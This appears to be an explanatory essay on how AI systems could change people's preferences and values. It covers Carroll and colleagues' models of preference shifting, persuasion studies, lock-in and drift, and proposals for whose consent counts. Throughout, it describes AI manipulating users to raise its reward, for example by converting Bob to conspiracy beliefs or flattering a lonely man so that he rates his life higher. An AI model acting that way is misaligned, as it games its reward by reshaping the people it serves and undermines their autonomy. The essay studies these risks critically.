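If the assistant scores each day by her taste on that day, which seems natural since she is the one listening, it does best by changing her taste whenever it plans for three days or more, because over n days folk songs earn 5n and the shift earns 9(n − 1). Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two possible reward functions and a shift that can't be reversed. If the average reward after the shift is higher than the best average without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the shift. In one of their examples, a man called Bob hates being shown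 conspiracy theories, and each one has a reward of −100 until they turn him into a believer, when each new one has a reward of 100. An AI that plans for at least three steps will convert him.

Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem. A news app that optimizes only for the next click does best by showing clickbait, even though its readers then stop trusting it. An app that optimized for the whole month would avoid that mistake, but it might get more clicks by changing what its readers want.

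People often understand their lives better in hindsight, which is a reason to judge by the woman's final taste. But that ignores her original taste, so the AI is rewarded for changing it from the first day. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training a language model on human ratings. A rater judges an answer after reading it, when any flattery or false confidence has already had its effect.

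If the assistant scores music by her original taste, it has no reason to play her dance music. But if a friend takes her to a jazz club and she loves it, the assistant would still score jazz by her old taste, and would do best by steering her back to folk songs. Serving an original wish can even require changing the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there while he grew miserable.

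They compare eight rules, and each either rewards some unwelcome influence or is too cautious to be much use. One of the cautious rules lets the AI act only if the result scores higher than doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have, so in Bob's case the AI does nothing.

We also can't tell from the numbers which influence is objectionable. A piano teacher might make her pupil spend a dull day on scales, after which the pupil enjoys playing far more than she ever enjoyed listening. The numbers could be the same as for the music assistant, yet most people would thank the teacher.

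### How far AI moves people's opinions

In the model, the assistant can change a person at will. The best evidence on how far real systems can do so comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

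The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control chat did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had since been coached.

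In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p compared with the control group, and talking to AI raised it by about 21p.

Most of this effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, and 2,782 rated the policies a second time. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither canvassers nor AI had any detectable effect on a new gift. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but it covers a much longer period than earlier work. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

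Changes in how people feel about others can also fade. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats chatted for five minutes with a bot about how Republicans think about environmental policy. They felt warmer towards Republicans afterwards, but most of the increase was gone within a week.

### An opinion is not yet a value

Someone who changes her mind about a policy may have learned only about how to get what she already wants, like the child who finds out that the chocolate is in the cupboard. Much of the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured was probably of this kind. The average number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between types of persuader, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

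People don't always act on a new opinion, and they may act without changing their opinion much. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most.

To show that an AI has changed someone's values, an experimenter would need to find that the person cares about something new, that the new concern affects their choices on other subjects, and that it lasts after the conversation. No study has yet shown all three, but two come closer than the rest.

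*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and others with a chatbot that avoided discussing morality. On a nine-point scale, the persuasive chatbot raised low ratings from 3.2 to 4.4 on average and lowered high ones from 7.5 to about 7. Both changes remained two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, so they don't seem to have noticed the persuasion.

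The experiment does not fully support the paper's title, because people rated the same cases each time. Someone who has heard a good excuse for one manager may rate that case differently but care about fairness as much as before. The chatbot also always pushed people away from the end of the scale they started nearer, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people answer twice. The control cases would hardly show this effect, because their ratings started at an average of about 5.4. Teng and colleagues say further analyses rule it out, but a larger study should choose the direction at random.

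Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values more directly and used chatbots that weren't meant to persuade anyone. They asked 200 American adults to advise people with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Before advising on the second of three dilemmas, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text about it. After each dilemma, everyone filled in a standard questionnaire about what matters to them.

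People who had chatted with an AI gave more weight than the readers to personal values, especially success and power, and less to values that concern other people. The difference was between 0.31 and 0.43 points on a six-point scale, and all three AI systems moved people in the same direction. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which people considered without AI.

Rahman and colleagues explain this by separating a person's values, which usually change over years, from the values on her mind when she makes a decision. Even a brief shift could matter, because if she accepts the job while thinking mostly about success, she will be living in the other city long after her priorities have returned to normal.

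A conversation of ten or fifteen minutes is a poor test of the social view, so studies of such conversations are weak evidence that AI has little lasting effect on values. The Norwegian recruits' new views about housework faded once they were around different people, but an assistant on someone's phone stays with them. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations make the effects last or grow.

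### What influence means on the other views

If the woman has a stable utility function, the assistant can't change what she ultimately wants, but it can make the evidence misleading. After a long talk about careers, she may say that she wants a promotion more than she really does. The assistant could correct for this by asking her on another day, or by giving more weight to what she said before they spoke. Carroll and colleagues list extrapolated volition among the rules that pick one reward function as correct and score everything by it. Such a rule gives an answer in the dance-music case if somebody knows which function is correct. If she always wanted to enjoy music as much as possible, and dance music is a better way of doing that, then the shift benefits her, scoring 81 against 50.

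The assistant also can't change her innate drives, such as hunger or the wish to be liked, at least for now. But it can provide praise, and so train her to value whatever it praises, much as praise in the village and the city trained the twin sisters differently. An AI that took her drives as its target would still have the right target, but her present tastes would be a worse guide to those drives. If Steven Byrnes is right that we take unconditional admirers for granted, an assistant that praised everything might soon have little effect, while one that learned to ration its praise could have much more.

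The danger is greatest if designers accept that people want only to find life meaningful, and then train an AI on how meaningful its users say their lives feel. Suppose a lonely man rates his life at 4 out of 10. If the AI encouraged him for a year, he might join a lifeboat crew and rate it at 8. If it told him every evening that his diary is profound and that nobody else understands him as well as it does, he might rate his life at 7 within a week. Suppose the AI's reward is the sum of his weekly ratings over 52 weeks. Encouragement would bring a reward of 51 × 4 + 8 = 212 if his rating stayed at 4 until the last week, while flattery would bring 4 + 51 × 7 = 361.

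This would have the same effect as the pill that made counting grass feel meaningful, but nobody would have offered him a choice. It could also make him less likely to look for a crew to join, since he would no longer feel that anything was missing. On Susan Wolf's view, the assistant has given him only the feeling of meaning, but his ratings don't show the difference between that feeling and actual meaning.

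### Lock-in and drift

An assistant that is careful never to lead its user anywhere new can still hold her back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everybody has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a record of its user's values, and because she trusts it, it pulls her towards that record. Leaving out her friends and chance, we can write their rule for how her values change as

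new V = V + w × (E − V) + α × (M − V)

where V is her present position on some scale of values, E is the position that would suit her circumstances, M is the assistant's record, w is how fast she learns from experience and α is how strongly the assistant pulls.

Suppose that she and the record both start at 0, and her circumstances change so that 10 would now suit her. Let w be 0.2 and α be 0.3, and let each step be a month. Without an assistant, she reaches 6.7 after five months and continues towards 10. If the assistant never updates its record, she gets stuck at 4, where the two pulls balance (0.2 × 6 = 0.3 × 4). If it updates the record by a tenth of the gap every month, she eventually reaches 10, but is only at 4.2 after five months.

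This is **lock-in**, in which values stay fixed even though people have reason to change them. Tomašev and colleagues add that the user may not notice, because an assistant that agrees with her seems trustworthy even when the values they share don't fit the world around them. However, their model assumes that the values to aim for are the ones that suit a society. By that standard, someone who opposed slavery in a slave-owning society had values that needed correcting. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting a society can be a moral duty, but their model doesn't represent that.

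Whole groups can lock in too. In the model of Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, users tell an AI what they believe, and it pools their beliefs and reports the result back to them. Each user takes the report as independent confirmation, although it partly consists of her own opinion. She becomes more confident and tells the AI so, and her opinion gets counted again. With N − 1 users, the group is certain to settle on a false belief if

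(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is how far the AI trusts each user and λ₂ is how far each user trusts the AI, with 1 meaning full trust. With 100 users and trust of only 0.2 on each side, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, well above the threshold. The users in this model never talk to one another, though, and it concerns a quantity with a true value that everyone keeps measuring. If there is no true value for how much to care about strangers, it is less clear what a false belief would be, but there may also be nothing to pull people back from a bad consensus.

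Qiu and colleagues also looked at real messages from people using OpenAI's models. The variety of ideas in these messages fell suddenly after some new versions were released, and stayed lower. But variety rose over time in some cases, and people may use a new version for different tasks, so this is only weak evidence that the models were feeding users' beliefs back to them.

The opposite risk is **drift**, in which values change without anyone choosing the change or having a reason for it. In *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, Vallinder describes how cultural habits can spread or vanish because of what people happen to copy, especially in small populations. A few AI models that advise hundreds of millions of people are like a very small population of teachers, so a quirk in one of them could spread to a large part of the world. The push towards success and power that Rahman and colleagues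 found may be such a quirk, since nobody had asked for it.

Designers can't remove both risks by adjusting how fast an assistant updates its picture of a user's values. If it updates slowly, it keeps holding her to her old values, but if it updates quickly, it will record any new values as what she wants, even when its own remarks led her to them.

### Whose permission counts

The simplest remedy is for the AI to learn what people value as of a certain date and ignore later changes. This removes its most direct reason to change anyone's values, and it suits short jobs such as booking a holiday. Over a lifetime, it would serve people like the woman from the village very badly, because her assistant would keep finding strangers for her to feed even though her values had changed.

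Designers could instead allow only the changes that people endorse. Permission given beforehand works well when a smoker asks for help quitting, but people can change their minds. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her some. People also can't always judge a change in advance. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform a person, so holding her to her current values may keep her from the experiences that would change them. Permission given afterwards is too easy to get, because the change itself can make a person approve of it, as when Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist and is then glad to be one.

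The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes weighing a person's past, present and expected future values together. Suppose the woman's folk-loving self gets 70% of the weight and her possible dance-loving self, who would score folk songs at 0, gets 30%. Then folk songs are worth 0.7 × 50 = 35 and the shift is worth 0.3 × 90 = 27, so the assistant should not change her. With weights of 60% and 40%, folk songs are worth 30 and the shift 36, so it should. The proposal counts all of her selves, but the answer depends on the weights, and the assistant decides whether the dance-loving self will ever exist.

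*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that whether an AI should follow a change in someone's moral judgements depends on what caused it. A person's later answer is the better guide if she has thought harder about the case, but her earlier answer is better if she has started to skip half the information. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) combines several tests, including whether the person endorses the change on reflection and whether the system has kept its influence within limits. It asks for stricter guarantees from systems that remember their users and talk to them for years than from systems with a brief effect. It concedes that any such scheme needs a prior view of which changes are improvements.

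The remaining proposal is to protect the way people form values together, without deciding what those values should be. Vallinder thinks cultural evolution gives us reason to avoid locking in values too early and to keep society open to variation and competition. For AI, this might mean many assistants with different outlooks, and tools that get people talking to one another, as the moral graph is meant to do. Developers could also measure an assistant's influence by giving it to some volunteers and not to others, then comparing how their values change over a year. They should not reward the assistant for any difference.

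Protecting the social process by which people form their values doesn't guarantee that those values will be good. People formed their values together for centuries in societies that kept serfs and slaves, and parents and preachers have rarely asked permission to shape what others value. Someone would also have to decide which influences belong to the process and which interfere with it. But people already leave the future to their children without knowing what their children will want. This is bearable partly because each generation has been able to undo some of the last one's mistakes. That is a reason to worry more about values being locked in than about values drifting, as long as enough people with different values remain to notice the drift and argue against it.
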